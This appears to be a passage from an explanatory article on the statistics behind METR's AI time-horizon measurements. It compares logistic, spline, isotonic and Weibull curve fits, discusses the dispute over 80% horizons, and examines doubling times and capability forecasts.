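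Besides being fitted separately, METR's splines had 15 knots and minimised squared error, while the shared spline had four interior knots and modelled the log-odds. Separate splines with four interior knots, also fitted in log-odds, would be a fairer comparison. The 26 AI models also provide less than 26 times as much evidence about f as one model would, because they all attempted the same tasks. If the 10-minute tasks in the suite are unusually easy, they are probably easy for every model.

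Repeated attempts at the same task add even less information. If attempts were independent and the logistic curve gave the right success rates, an AI model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83% of cases.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. Because this happened on about two thirds of the tasks, six attempts provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. GPT-5 consistently passed or consistently failed most tasks near its horizon, so its curve declines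 gradually largely because it averages over tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with the abilities from their second fit. After rescaling, the abilities explained 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, and matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's graph therefore seems to be a very good record of how AI models' ability on this suite has grown, even where the horizon is not the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The agreement depends on f being close to a straight line over most of its range, and that line might not continue for longer tasks.

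### Isotonic regression and related tasks

In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) fitted an isotonic regression and a logistic curve separately for each of 18 AI models released between March 2023 and December 2025. In five-fold cross-validation, isotonic regression had a Brier score of 0.1115, which was 8% better than the logistic curve's 0.1212. Its log loss was only 2% better.

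Gulyas does not state whether the folds kept task families together. If they did not, the comparison probably favours isotonic regression, which can follow the results of a few similar tasks much more closely than a two-parameter curve can. If tasks were assigned to five folds at random, a task from a family of three would have at least one relative in the fitting data about 96% of the time. METR held out whole families, and it does not list isotonic regression among the fits that came close to the best. Gulyas's logistic curve also had a separate slope for each AI model, and both METR and Nguyen and Fithian had found that separate slopes predict less well than a shared one. His result is therefore weak evidence that isotonic regression would predict new kinds of task better than the best logistic fit.

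Gulyas's 50% and 80% horizons show what happens when a crossing point passes through a flat stretch of the fitted curve. He also calculated an average task length from the whole curve.

| AI model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Whole-curve average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 2.0 min | 14.5 min | 12.1 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 2.4 min | 45.4 min | 16.9 min |
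| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 21.7 min | 57.8 min | 51.6 min |

Between the first two versions, the 50% horizon tripled, while the other two measures rose by 20% and 40%. Between the second and third, the 50% horizon rose by only 27%, although the whole-curve average tripled and the 80% horizon grew ninefold. The big improvement therefore appears to come in October 2024 by the 50% horizon but in February 2025 by the 80% horizon. The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes could explain both jumps, because a small change in the height of a nearly flat curve greatly shifts where it crosses 50% or 80%.

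### The dispute over 80% horizons

METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. According to one of the critiques that Nguyen and Fithian cite, METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. It starts from the fact that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for AI, so an 80% horizon could be the length at which a model passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it passes a randomly chosen task 80% of the time.

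The difference can be large. Suppose an AI model has a 50% horizon of four hours, its log-odds of success fall by 1 with each doubling of task length, and tasks of the same length vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds. For tasks of average difficulty, the 80% horizon is 92 minutes. For randomly chosen tasks, it is about 31 minutes, because the unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than the unusually easy ones raise it. The two definitions agree at 50%, where those effects cancel.

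For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the critique estimated 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. The second definition is more useful for deciding whether to give AI a task, since nobody knows in advance whether a particular task will be unusually hard for it.

METR's method is closer to the second definition than those numbers suggest. It fits one curve to all the tasks, easy and hard, so differences in difficulty already make the curve shallower and shorten the 80% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's second fit averages over these differences explicitly. The critique's fit also treated each recorded task length as exact, so it counted some of the error in the lengths as variation in difficulty, which makes the 80% horizon too short.

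METR's alternative fits raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, the opposite direction from the critique. METR guesses that correcting for errors in the task lengths should add perhaps 20%. Nguyen and Fithian's held-out scores show that a shared spline estimates 80% horizons somewhat better than a shared-slope logistic does, but the scores don't establish how much of the variation in difficulty is real. Better measurements of how long the tasks take people would help settle that.

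### Weibull curves and very high success rates

The disagreement grows at higher success rates. One of METR's alternatives, which an outside analyst had already fitted to the same data, comes from the statistics of survival:

p(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The curve models failure on a task the way survival analysis models death. The risk of failure is the same in every minute of the task if κ is 1, and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Plotted from hard tasks to easy ones, this is the log-Gompertz curve from the earlier comparison of S-curves, which approaches 100% slowly.

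The outside fits gave a κ below 1 for every AI model, and about 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest. This could mean that a model becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk of failure were constant within each task, because the longer tasks that a model passes would mostly be the easy ones. The results record only whether a model passed, not when it went wrong, so they are consistent with both explanations.

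In the outside analysis, the Weibull curve did better for seven AI models and the logistic curve did better for another seven. METR found similar held-out errors for the two. But the curves imply very different horizons at high success rates. The table compares a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 to a logistic curve with the same 50% horizon, ten hours, and the same steepness at that point.

| Success rate | Logistic horizon | Weibull horizon |
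|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 1 h 53 min | 1 h 31 min |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 9 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

METR does not publish 99% horizons. Its researchers estimated in a January 2026 note that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, more than the whole suite contains. This matches the earlier rule that no failures in n independent attempts rule out failure rates above about 3/n, which is 1% when n is 300. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of those tasks be broken or wrongly scored.

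Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 computational mathematics problems. They measured each problem's length as the geometric mean of the five fastest human solving times. METR's logistic curve gave the strongest systems 50% horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours. They also tested the survival curve with κ = 1, in which success decays exponentially with problem length. After they grouped the problems into bins, this curve typically explained 92% of the variation in log success. Binning removes much of the scatter between problems, so the result shows that a constant risk of failure is compatible with the averages. It does not show that a constant risk describes single problems or fits better than METR's curve.

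### Doubling times, horizons and forecasts

The rapid growth in time horizons appeared in every analysis that measured it. Gulyas estimated how long horizons took to double with both of his fits:

| Measure | Logistic | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 121 days | 130 days |
| 80% horizon | 121 days | 111 days |
| Whole-curve average | 128 days | 130 days |

Changing the curve has little effect on the growth rate because the horizons cover such a wide range. In Gulyas's isotonic fits, the 50% horizon grew from 3.1 minutes for GPT-4 to 6.2 hours for GPT-5.2, or 6.9 doublings. Making only GPT-5.2's horizon 50% longer would add 0.6 doublings and raise the growth rate between the two models by about 8%. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would not change the growth rate.

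*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the human completion times instead of the curve. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the completion times as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

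Changing the tasks also moved individual horizons. When METR (2026) expanded its suite from about 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI models, the new values differed somewhat but generally fell within the old intervals. Small differences in horizon between AI models are therefore poor evidence about which is more capable. In METR's January note, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the note's author writes that he does not know whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

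No choice of curve can make up for a lack of long tasks. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. In November, METR published its next assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

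Forecasts depend on a second curve, fitted to the horizons over time, and the data constrain its shape much less. METR found that exponential growth fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. But the critique that disputed the 80% horizons also fitted four growth curves to the newer results from 2023 onwards, including one exponential, two that accelerate beyond an exponential and one that levels off. All four had a Brier score of 0.067, and adding the older models back to 2019 did not show which fitted best. Each AI model contributes only one point to this graph, however many tasks it attempts, so a better success curve for each model would do little to help choose between the growth curves.

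At a doubling time of 121 days, a 12-hour horizon would take about 460 days to reach 167 hours, a month of working time. At 130 days it would take about 494, so choosing between the logistic and isotonic estimates moves the forecast by about 34 days. According to METR's January note, changing the assumed acceleration in one prominent forecasting model can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.
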